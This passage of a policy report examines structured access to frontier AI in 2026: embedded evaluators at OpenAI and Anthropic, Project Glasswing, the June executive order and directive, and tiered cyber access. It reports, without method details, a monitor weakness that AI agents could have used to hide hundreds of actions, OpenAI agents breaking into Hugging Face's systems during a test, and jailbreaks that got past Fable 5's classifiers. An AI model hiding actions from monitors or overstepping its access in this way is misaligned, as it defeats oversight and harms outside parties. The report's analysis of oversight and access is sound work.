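Recent reviews by METR relied on much more than queries. For its review of Anthropic's pilot risk report, METR (2025) received internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. For its review of Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users or developer, METR (2026) could read the unredacted text and judge whether the redactions were justified.

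Access was less complete for Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Its section on AI systems that automate research relied substantially on unpublished tests, monitoring and a staff survey. METR (2026) had seen some of this evidence through other projects, but did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave it out of the report.

Evaluators may also be unable to publish all they learn. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which METR examined risks at several companies and let them withdraw without public notice. METR agreed to remove some interesting supporting details, and the report does not always mention the omissions. METR writes that its work depends on good relationships with companies, and that this affected the design of the pilot and how readily it challenged redactions. In some cases it refrained from making an unflattering claim.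 Readers of such a report learn things that no outsider could find through an API, but they can't fully judge what METR omitted.

### Embedded evaluators at OpenAI and Anthropic

Testing a finished model shortly before release may miss problems that arise during training or while staff use the model internally. Embedded evaluators, who work inside the company, can look for these problems earlier.

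In a pilot from 21 July to 11 August 2026, OpenAI let one researcher from each of two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal monitoring system. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, while under escort and using OpenAI's devices. They found several weaknesses, including one that AI agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary whose redactions the evaluators could not disclose.

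This pilot is among the best evidence for inside access, because the weaknesses were in the company's own monitoring system. Querying a model through an ordinary API probably would not have revealed them.

Evaluators also investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems in July. They had six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), a critical article from a magazine whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI. The evaluators had more material than they had time to read, so they had to delegate a large part of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers.

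In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to host embedded evaluators with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar promise. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and that OpenAI endorsed their "editorial independence". Later that month, OpenAI published principles for outside assessors that included time for the company to fix problems before publication, according to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026).

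As of 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to people familiar with the private negotiations. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to competitors. Anthropic disputed that this account described all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports. Anthropic's position appears to have softened within days.

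The table shows the main arrangements that followed.

| Evaluator and company | Access | Main limits | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, October | Six staff with company computers, office space and roughly the system access of Anthropic's own risk teams | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can publicly question |
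| SecureBio at Anthropic, October | Material for a review of one chapter of a risk report, on chemical and biological weapons | Narrow scope | Anthropic's approval needed |
| Apollo at OpenAI, November | Six staff for four months; selected models, training data, monitoring systems and approved employees | Agreed models, periods and questions only | Own conclusions; OpenAI can redact supporting evidence |
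| METR at OpenAI, November | Saved copies of a model, records of its behaviour and monitoring data from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run in the first phase | Terms not stated in the press reports |

CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes METR's arrangement at Anthropic as the highest of three tiers. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest. METR's access comes close to what Amodei promised, although the ban on seeing the model's architecture could prevent some white-box tests.

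OpenAI's programme is more limited. On 16 November, OpenAI named Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they can use resources such as source code, training data and saved copies of models, depending on the task. But Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) notes that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. OpenAI agreed not to hide data simply because they are unfavourable.

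Limits on talking to staff are a particular problem. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they discuss anything substantial. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, said that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

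*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains that Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, welcomes the programme but concludes that it does not fulfil Altman's promise. The terms support his conclusion, and according to Mother Jones, OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed.

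Goodfire's role may change the situation that Charnock and colleagues described in January. Goodfire specialises in interpretability and will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models, which would give an outside organisation a form of white-box access to a closed model. But the analysis is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks like contract work. It could show that such access is safe and practical without giving the public an independent assessment.

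Evaluators' financial ties to the companies they assess are a related concern. Anthropic named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator and pays for its work directly. Accenture already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic has also discussed pilots with non-profits that would use their own money. Self-funding would remove one conflict of interest, but Anthropic would still choose which evaluators to admit.

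## How were the most capable models of 2026 given to selected users only?

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI gave their most capable models to selected customers for practical work, mainly to find and fix software flaws. In this arrangement, called *trusted access*, a developer vets users and gives those it approves a more capable or less restricted model than the public gets. The US government soon became involved in choosing the users, and in June it issued an order that led Anthropic to withdraw two models from everyone.

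### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review of whether it might damage the company's own systems. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which documents the model's tests, Mythos Preview could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and work out how to exploit them without human help. Anthropic decided to offer it only to a limited number of partners, under terms that allow defensive cybersecurity work.

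Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, did not require this restriction. The company had concluded under that policy that catastrophic risks remained low, so it apparently could have released the model without breaking its own rules.

The programme for these partners, Project Glasswing, started on 7 April. The twelve launch partners were Anthropic itself, Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Maintainers of open-source software could apply through a separate programme. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free usage and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

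Mythos Preview had by then found thousands of serious flaws. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tools had tested five million times without detecting the flaw. The maintainers had fixed both before Anthropic described them. For many unrepaired flaws, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a code that hides the details but will let the company prove later what it knew.

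On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the main criterion was that a successful attack on the organisation's code could be catastrophic. The company estimated that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. New partners had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also got access.

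This criterion favours the makers of widely used software. A waterworks that serves 50,000 people is unlikely to qualify on its own, but it benefits if the company that supplies its control software is a partner and fixes the software.

Outsiders may still get access to a model even if its developer chooses partners carefully. Bloomberg reported in April that unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos Preview. As with shared weights, the risk grows with the number of recipients. Anthropic can close an intruder's account, but the intruder may already have found flaws to exploit.

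### One model in two versions

On 9 June, Anthropic released a single underlying model under two names, Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for the Glasswing partners. Fable 5 comes with classifiers, separate AI systems that detect signs of misuse. Anthropic said that when a classifier detects a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt at distillation, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user is told. For Mythos 5, Anthropic lifted the cyber safeguards. It also planned to let a small number of life scientists use the model with the biology and chemistry safeguards lifted but the cyber safeguards in place.

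People outside the programme had no access to Mythos Preview, whereas an accountant or a novelist gets nearly all of Fable 5 and would need to be selected only for the blocked subjects. Anthropic reported that more than 95% of sessions involved no switch to the older model. That figure is an average over all users, so it is a poor guide to how often a security engineer or a biologist is switched. At launch, for example, Fable 5 passed most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8.

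When the model is published this way, most of the protection depends on the classifiers. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities, and found none. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. A week before the launch, when Anthropic expanded Glasswing, it wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards strong enough for general release. On 9 June it described its safeguards as robust enough. Anthropic may have finished the work in between, but the change shows how much outsiders had to rely on the company's judgement.

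The controls also affect privacy. Anthropic keeps the requests and answers of everyone who uses these models, including business customers, for 30 days to investigate attacks that span many requests. It says it logs every time an employee looks at this data and doesn't use the data for training.

### What the June executive order provides

President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June, a few hours after Anthropic expanded Glasswing. The order gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered, based on classified tests of their cyber abilities.

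The framework lets a developer ask the government whether a model under development is covered, give the government access to a covered model for a limited time, and work with the government to select "trusted partners" that will get early access. This early access is meant to make critical infrastructure more secure.

Press accounts differ on the time limit. The Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026), for example, describes it as up to 30 days before a broader release. Under the order, the government may have access for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release the model "to other trusted partners". A developer that gives the government a model on 1 September and allows the full 30 days could therefore give it to selected companies on 1 October and to the public in December, or never. A reader of the press account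 might expect a public release on 1 October. The limit is a maximum, so a developer could agree to a shorter period.

An earlier draft had allowed 90 days. In *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis from the American lobbying firm BGR, Sean Cooksey calls the reduction a minor win for the technology industry. He adds that companies still fear the voluntary system will later become mandatory. Under the order, the section on frontier models cannot be read as authorising a compulsory licence or approval before release.

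According to the Center for American Progress (2026), a think tank, the administration reportedly completed the framework in early August but declined to publish it. Without the text, outsiders can't check how the government and a developer are supposed to choose partners, or what happens when they disagree.

### How two models went offline

On 12 June, ten days after the order, Anthropic received a US government directive barring all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The directive applied inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic couldn't verify its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, three days after Fable 5's public release.

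The directive relied on export controls, a different legal basis from the voluntary framework. The order's assurance about compulsory licences covers only the powers in its own section and doesn't prevent officials from using other powers. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises that AI developers and their customers now need to consider whether to check users' nationality.

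The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found prompts that got past Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software flaws and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that less capable models, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. All eight models Anthropic tested on the exploit could produce the same demonstration, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

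On this account, the bypass added little risk. Anthropic warned that if the same standard applied to everyone, recalling models over such narrow bypasses would essentially stop new releases by all leading developers. A government could reasonably answer that one bypass may be a sign of worse ones, and that it needs time to find out. But this doesn't explain why the directive included Mythos 5, whose vetted users already had the cyber safeguards lifted and so had no need to bypass them. A worry about foreign access to the model would explain it better. Anthropic says the directive gave no specific details of the security concern, and much of the public account of the evidence comes from the company.

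The first reversal came on 26 June. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) describes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" but left the restrictions on Fable 5 unchanged. Earlier that month, about 200 firms had access to Mythos through Glasswing. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) cites reports that the partial clearance covered around 100 organisations, all American.

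The department lifted the controls completely on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, after almost three weeks offline. Foreign partners still had to wait for Mythos 5. Anthropic said it was still working with the government to extend access to the remaining Glasswing partners in the United States and abroad. Partners could presumably keep using Mythos Preview during the shutdown, since the directive didn't affect Anthropic's other models.

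Before Fable 5 came back, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic promised the government early access to important new models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside government testers, a significant amount of computing power, and prompt reports of serious jailbreaks. Wingrove and Metz found it unclear what the government had required.

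Anthropic and several Glasswing partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, also began work on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. In the draft, a jailbreak scores higher if it

- takes the user further beyond what existing tools can do
- works for more kinds of attack
- takes less effort to turn into an attack
- is easier for other people to find.

The Amazon researchers' technique would probably score low on at least the first of these criteria. A shared scale could shorten the next dispute, but the companies drafting it have an interest in setting a high threshold for recalling their products.

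### GPT-5.6 Sol and its approved customers

On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's letter, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol and two cheaper models, Terra and Luna, but offered all three to only about 20 customers. OpenAI said that the government had asked for a limited preview and that these customers' "participation has been shared with the government". It planned to make the models generally available within weeks.

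OpenAI's wording does not make clear whether officials were told about the customers or had to approve them. The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the government approved access customer by customer. It called this the first time an American company had launched a leading model under a government-managed access list. TechSpot (2026) relays a report in *The Information* that OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman told staff about case-by-case approval. In July, the press reported that the White House was choosing who received new models, which the White House denied.

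These accounts may be partly compatible. If OpenAI proposed the names and officials accepted or rejected them, the White House could truthfully deny having drawn up the list, even though it had power over who got the model.

According to TechSpot, the White House offices responsible for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy had raised concerns. The administration wanted American intelligence agencies to look for threats before criminals and hostile governments could use the models. The criteria for approving customers were unclear.

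The restriction also seems broader than this aim required. OpenAI said Terra performed about as well as the existing GPT-5.5 at half the price. Delaying Terra therefore did little to keep new abilities from attackers, unless its lower price mattered to them. The case for delaying Sol was stronger. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that approved organisations could also use versions of the models with relaxed safeguards.

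### From invitations to applications

OpenAI began selecting users before the government asked it to. By early June it was vetting security researchers and organisations for access to a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer restrictions, which they could use to look for flaws and study malicious software. In September it split access to GPT-6 Astra in a similar way. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI reserved the model's strongest cyber functions for a small group. Google also restricted initial access to Gemini 4 Argon, which it announced on 30 September.

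Anthropic moved towards open applications in stages. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense*, a notice from Thailand's cybersecurity agency, reports that in August security teams could apply for adjusted safeguards on Opus and Sonnet, models the public can also buy, and that access to Mythos was to follow. Anthropic opened Mythos to applicants on 6 October, and its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers.

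| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, checking suspected flaws | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids and transfers between banks |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
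| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but high demand was causing delays | None, because Anthropic reviews each case in depth with the US government |

An applicant's tier depends on their work and the evidence about them. An individual who reports security flaws for rewards shows an identity document, may have to take a live photograph, and describes the work. A firm that sells penetration tests needs recognised credentials. A smaller firm without them can instead show that it has been registered for at least a year, employs two certified testers, and has recently worked for clients. For Red Team Access, organisations must also confirm that they carry out background checks and use secure logins. No tier permits extortion, mass destruction of data or election interference.

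These rules are much clearer than the April invitations, but the first partners keep an advantage. Anthropic moved existing Glasswing members into Specialized Access. New applicants for that tier have to show they need to do something Red Team Access doesn't allow, and Anthropic tells them that running critical infrastructure isn't enough by itself. Some organisations that joined in spring might not qualify if they applied now.

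Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a newer model that vetted security teams and life scientists could apply for by late November. Life scientists apply through their own verification programme. The model's starting price was $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about a third of the price of Mythos Preview.

Anthropic's test results show how the purpose of the restriction has changed. On one cybersecurity test, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.6% without its safeguards, while the restricted Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7%. In April, Anthropic kept a dangerous ability from the public by withholding the model. By autumn, the public could use Opus 5.5, which was at least as good on this test, but classifiers blocked the dangerous ability. Vetting now mainly decides who may use a model without those classifiers.

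### Does a head start help defenders?

The main argument for selecting users is that it lets defenders repair software flaws before attackers have an equally good tool. A model that finds flaws helps both sides, but the software's owner can fix a flaw permanently, forcing attackers to find another. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards. Open-weight models have recently trailed closed ones by only a few months, so the head start is likely to be short.

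After a flaw is found, someone has to confirm that it is real, report it to the maintainer, write a repair and get users to install it. The Glasswing partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about two months, and Anthropic says these later steps are now the bottleneck. Three security organisations warned in a joint report, cited by CyberScoop, that attackers using AI were likely to overwhelm many organisations in the near term by finding and exploiting flaws faster than defenders could repair them. Adding more partners could lengthen the backlog unless they also help with repairs. Many partners did use Mythos Preview to write repairs.

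The count of flaws shows that the partners used the model on a large scale, but not how many attacks they prevented or how many of the flaws they would have found with other tools. According to CyberScoop, a product based on the publicly available Opus 4.8 helped repair more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, so defenders can also repair many flaws without special access.

A better test would compare similar organisations with and without access, recording how quickly they repaired flaws and how often attackers broke in. Glasswing can't easily provide this comparison because Anthropic chose partners for the importance of their software. The partners' experience also may not apply to a small company with no security team. Anthropic could have made the comparison possible by giving access in random order to organisations that had already qualified.

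Selecting users also gives the developer the controls over misuse that Shevlane described for GPT-3, with stricter vetting. Because only a few hundred organisations have access, the developer's staff can follow up suspicious activity individually. But the developer can verify a company's registration more easily than an employee's intentions.

### Favouritism and exclusion

Companies that want access now have to persuade an AI developer. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview. Selective access lets Anthropic and OpenAI keep dangerous abilities away from most people while still selling them to others, and both companies were considering selling shares to the public at the time. Their commercial interests and security arguments therefore support the same policy, so outsiders can't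 easily tell whether a particular decision was made for commercial or security reasons.

Several launch partners also had a business interest in Mythos Preview. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products and compete with firms that weren't in the first group. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run the cloud services through which participants can reach the model. These companies also maintain some of the world's most important software, so their business interest doesn't show that Anthropic chose them as a favour. Axios left open whether firms with access would build products that others couldn't match.

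Exclusion is hard to avoid because so many users may need access. Anthropic estimated in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Glasswing had about 200 members, or at most one for every thousand who might need access. Mosk found that the April programme had no place for independent researchers who look for flaws. They can now apply, but only for the lowest of the three tiers. The executive order instructs officials to make security tools, including covered models where appropriate, easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to obtain, but it doesn't guarantee access.

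Foreign users are in a weaker position. In June, the American government cut off every foreigner's access at once, regardless of record or employer, and restored access to American organisations first. A European electricity company may run the same software as an American one and face the same attackers. It benefits when American partners repair shared software, but it can't examine its own code with a model that another government has withdrawn. Companies outside the United States therefore have a reason to prefer open-weight models, even less capable ones, because nobody can cut off their access to them.

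The remaining objection concerns accountability. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access to its cyber programme at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. A rejected applicant can apply again after seven days, but Anthropic makes that decision too. In 2026 a government took part in the decisions, as Shevlane had suggested, but its criteria were less public than the company's. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent and fair legal process. In April it suggested that an independent body might eventually take over large security projects such as Glasswing.

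A public list of criteria would deal with part of this problem with few drawbacks. It wouldn't need to reveal which organisations had access or what flaws they had found. Attackers might learn how to make a convincing application, but they can learn much the same from the requirements that Anthropic already publishes.

### Proposals for user tiers

Researchers have proposed several ways to make selection more systematic. Under Toh and Jain's MAIAM scheme, regulators would run the access tiers, so a company wouldn't decide alone which customers are trustworthy and would be less able to favour its business partners. But a regulator can favour domestic firms, as the events of June suggest, and would need enough expert staff to judge applications quickly. Anthropic's Specialized Access is a partial precedent because the US government helps to review applications, though the company runs the programme.

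Biology needs separate access tiers because its users and dangers differ from those in cybersecurity. BioTIER proposes differentiated access for biology, and other researchers propose tiers for data on hazardous pathogens. Data controls take effect before a model is trained. If a developer never obtains the most dangerous data, its model can't learn from them directly, but the controls have no effect on a model that has already learned enough from other sources. Anthropic's plan to lift the biology safeguards for selected scientists while keeping the cyber safeguards applies separate tiers to a finished model. A vaccine researcher, for example, has no obvious need for help breaking into computers.

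Of these ideas, companies have tried selecting users by profession and by type of work with real customers. They have shown that they can vet hundreds of organisations and run one model with different safeguards for different groups, but not that the vetting picks the right people. To judge that, outsiders would need to know how many applicants each company rejected, which countries and types of organisation they came from, how many successfully appealed or reapplied, and how many approved accounts the company later closed for misuse.

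## Where do company policies and laws fall short of what the research recommends?

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI worked out many of their rules for selecting users while they were already selecting them. Kembery and colleagues had warned in 2024 that such decisions were unlikely to go well by default, citing commercial incentives, the difficulty of passing AI laws and the lack of international agreement. They also faulted the research for having too little data, poor concepts and a narrow focus on public access and model weights. They advised companies to test models under different access styles within six months, and to publish criteria for extending, withdrawing and refusing access within twelve. Both periods have ended, and companies have followed the advice only in part.

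### Are the three faults still there?

Much of the early work reasoned about what might happen, but researchers have since measured a good deal about models and their users. OpenAI studied what tampering could do to gpt-oss-120b before publishing its weights, and Trišović and colleagues counted the models that scientists adopt. Researchers have rarely compared access styles directly, which would mean giving one model the same tasks through a chat window, an API, a fine-tuning service and a copy of the weights. Kembery and colleagues asked for such tests and for comparisons of expert prompt writers with ordinary users. We also do not know how many attacks the restrictions of 2026 prevented.

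However, some of the evidence companies need has existed for years. Researchers knew by 2023 that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training. A company that tests only the chat version of its model and then sells fine-tuning is ignoring this finding.

Kembery and colleagues complained that people used "open source" for very different arrangements, and that describing access as a spectrum from closed to open suggests that its effects change evenly from one end to the other. The vocabulary has improved since, as the OSI has defined the term and evaluators can use Charnock and colleagues' three levels of access to specify which internals and documents they need, and how much time.

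AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves with software tools, have made access harder to classify. Kembery and Reed expected that agents might change what each access style allows. Someone who can send an agent onto the internet from a chat window can do things that a chat user in 2023 could not, yet both have "chat access". The 2024 vocabulary describes what people can do with a model but has no separate term for what the model can reach on their behalf.

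The research has improved most in its scope, which used to be narrow. Studies now deal specifically with access for outside evaluators and vetted customers. There is less research on access for a developer's staff, even though the July break-in at Hugging Face began in one of OpenAI's own tests and involved no customer.

### What a Responsible Access Policy would contain

Kembery and Reed want companies to add a *Responsible Access Policy* to their safety frameworks. Kembery also led the paper on the three faults, so the proposal continues that paper's argument and does not independently confirm it.

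Under such a policy, a company tests what a model can do with each style of access. Kembery and Reed prioritize chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without help. They also want testers to check whether a style of access makes it easier to defeat safeguards against sexual abuse images and disinformation.

The company then assesses its user groups by their goals, resources, time and skill at getting results from a model. It has to repeat this assessment because skill spreads. If someone publishes software that gets much better results from a model, beginners can suddenly do what only experts could before.

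Finally, the company commits in advance to the conditions under which it will offer an access style to more people ("rolling forward") or withdraw it ("rolling back"). It promises not to open any style without a clear safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, and it names the people accountable for the decision. Kembery and Reed think advance commitments make companies more likely to comply, help governments judge whether self-regulation works, and let businesses plan around the access they expect to have.

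They suggest three versions of the policy: a long one for staff, a summary for the public and a short memo for government. For each major decision, the company would write a report on its tests, the expected risks and benefits, and what would make it change the decision. Barrett and colleagues similarly advise developers to record which safeguards they considered and why they chose the ones they did. They accept that a developer may leave security weaknesses out of the public version, especially if auditors can see them.

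Kembery and Reed acknowledge that the idea could backfire, because a vague policy might weaken support for legislation without making access decisions more responsible.

### The matrix for one hypothetical model

Kembery and Reed's grid of four access styles and four user groups is easier to understand with numbers. Suppose a company has trained a model that is good at exploiting software flaws. Testers give it 200 flawed programs and count how many it manages to break into:

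- 10 through the chat window, with the filters on
- 60 through the querying API, where a script can rephrase a refused request hundreds of times
- 130 after fine-tuning through the API
- 150 with the weights and no safeguards.

The best open-weight model available to the public reaches 90. The company decided in advance not to give the public any form of access that lets people do significantly better. It therefore offers them the chat window and the querying API, but not fine-tuning or the weights.

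With only 20 programs, the same success rates would give 13 successes for fine-tuning and 9 for the open model, a difference that could easily be due to chance. For this reason, Kembery and Reed ask companies to set significance levels before they test.

The company might then fill in the matrix as follows. Each cell gives a decision and the evidence it would need.

| User group | Chat interface | Querying API | Fine-tuning API | Downloadable weights |
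|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governments and safety institutes | Grant: ordinary safety tests | Grant: checks on who holds the logins | Grant: a plan for storing and deleting altered versions | Undecided: an inspection of the institute's own security |
| Trusted auditors and partners | Grant: ordinary safety tests | Grant: checks on staff and past work | Grant: a trial of screening the data they upload | Withhold: proof that hosted access misses serious faults could change this |
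| Research community | Grant: ordinary safety tests | Grant: the rate of misuse among approved researchers | Undecided: a closely monitored trial | Withhold: an estimate of the risk of a leak with hundreds of holders |
| Public | Grant: attempts by outsiders to break the filters | Grant: tests with automated, repeated attacks | Withhold: proof that screening brings the score down to 90 or below could change this | Withhold: worst-case tests, repeated as open models improve |

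A company could collect most of the evidence about access styles before release, since it only has to test its own model in several ways. Evidence about groups is harder to get. The company can check whether a laboratory is real, but it can't easily measure how likely its staff are to misuse a model or lose a password. Kembery and Reed expect modelling malicious users to be a significant challenge and want companies to get help from governments.

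Where the evidence is unclear, they suggest a sustained period of use through a secure, closely monitored API. For the researchers' fine-tuning cell, the company might admit 50 groups for three months and inspect what they upload. If it finds no misuse, it will have learned something about those 50 groups but less about the next 500. The months without evident misuse after GPT-2's first release were limited evidence in the same way.

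The company commits in advance to when it will change a cell. If an open-weight model later breaks into 135 of the programs, public fine-tuning no longer exceeds the limit, so the company reconsiders that cell. It continues to withhold the weights because they still score 150. The company would also need a fixed baseline to notice small risks adding up. If someone publishes a jailbreak that raises the chat score from 10 to 110, the company switches off answers about cybersecurity within a day, leaves everything else running and tells customers what has to happen before it restores those answers. The company can't make this kind of commitment for weights that people have already downloaded.

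### Anthropic's policy against this standard

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, version effective 8 July) is a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Its protections against models helping with chemical and biological weapons include "access controls for trusted users with exemptions to classifier guards". The policy doesn't define who counts as a trusted user.

The policy is much more specific about the outsiders who review Anthropic's risk reports. They need experience in testing for dangerous abilities, and reasons to be candid. They must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the individuals who do the work must not have close personal relationships with anyone there. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must approve the choice. Anthropic has also published detailed criteria for customers of its Cyber Verification Program. But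 the rule that the board must approve changes to the scaling policy does not cover the programme's terms.

Anthropic varies its risk assessment mainly by type of attacker. At the lowest threshold, developers should show that individuals and fairly small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the company's products or stealing the weights. Higher thresholds add well-funded teams, then leading states, and then insiders "up to and including the company's CEO". Kembery and Reed's matrix has no row for staff, so the policy is more complete than their proposal in this respect.

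Anthropic's policy is less complete on access styles, and it doesn't require anyone to use the evidence that exists on them. It groups everything Anthropic sells as "product surfaces", so an assessor could meet the policy's terms without testing the chat window, the API and any fine-tuning service separately.

The policy also doesn't clearly cover selective releases. Risk reports must cover "publicly deployed" models, and internal models that could pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports. A model that only vetted customers can use doesn't quite fit either category. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, does cover Mythos 5, but the policy would be clearer if it mentioned such models explicitly. The report assesses internal and external use separately for the danger that a model pursues harmful aims of its own. It concludes that for most forms of this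 danger, catastrophic harm from customers' use is unlikely compared with harm from use inside the company. Internal use, the row missing from the matrix, may therefore be the most important one, at least for this danger.

Anthropic's policy gives no conditions for withdrawing access from a user or group. Anthropic does promise to delay development and deployment in some situations, for example if it is clearly about to lead the industry with a model that could automate AI research and can't make a strong argument that the risk is contained. But a hospital that depends on Claude can't tell from this promise when it might lose access.

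Some of these gaps exist because evidence is missing. Nobody has shown which checks on applicants predict misuse, so companies don't yet have the evidence to define a trusted user well. Other gaps could be closed without new research, such as companies not telling customers how they would withdraw a service.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

In 2024, Kembery and Reed noted that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework mentioned limiting dangerous models to trusted parties but gave no criteria for choosing those parties. The rewritten *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas of dangerous capability, with a High and a Critical threshold.

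In August 2026, OpenAI began rewriting its safety rules again, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the need for stronger safeguards to the breach and to early evidence that Astra might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The company halted some of its work as a result. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that a significant number of research projects involving Astra or cybersecurity stayed on hold until they could meet a tougher security standard.

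This is some evidence that thresholds set in advance can influence decisions. A limit that OpenAI had published more than a year earlier helped restrict what its researchers could do. But the restriction applied inside the company and followed an incident that had harmed someone else.

OpenAI has since described its process in more detail in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November. A model moves from research to internal deployment and then to external deployment, and needs a safety review before each move. This amounts to the kind of roll-forward rule that Kembery and Reed recommend. However, the "external deployment" stage covers all outside users, from a person with a chat subscription to a firm with special cyber access.

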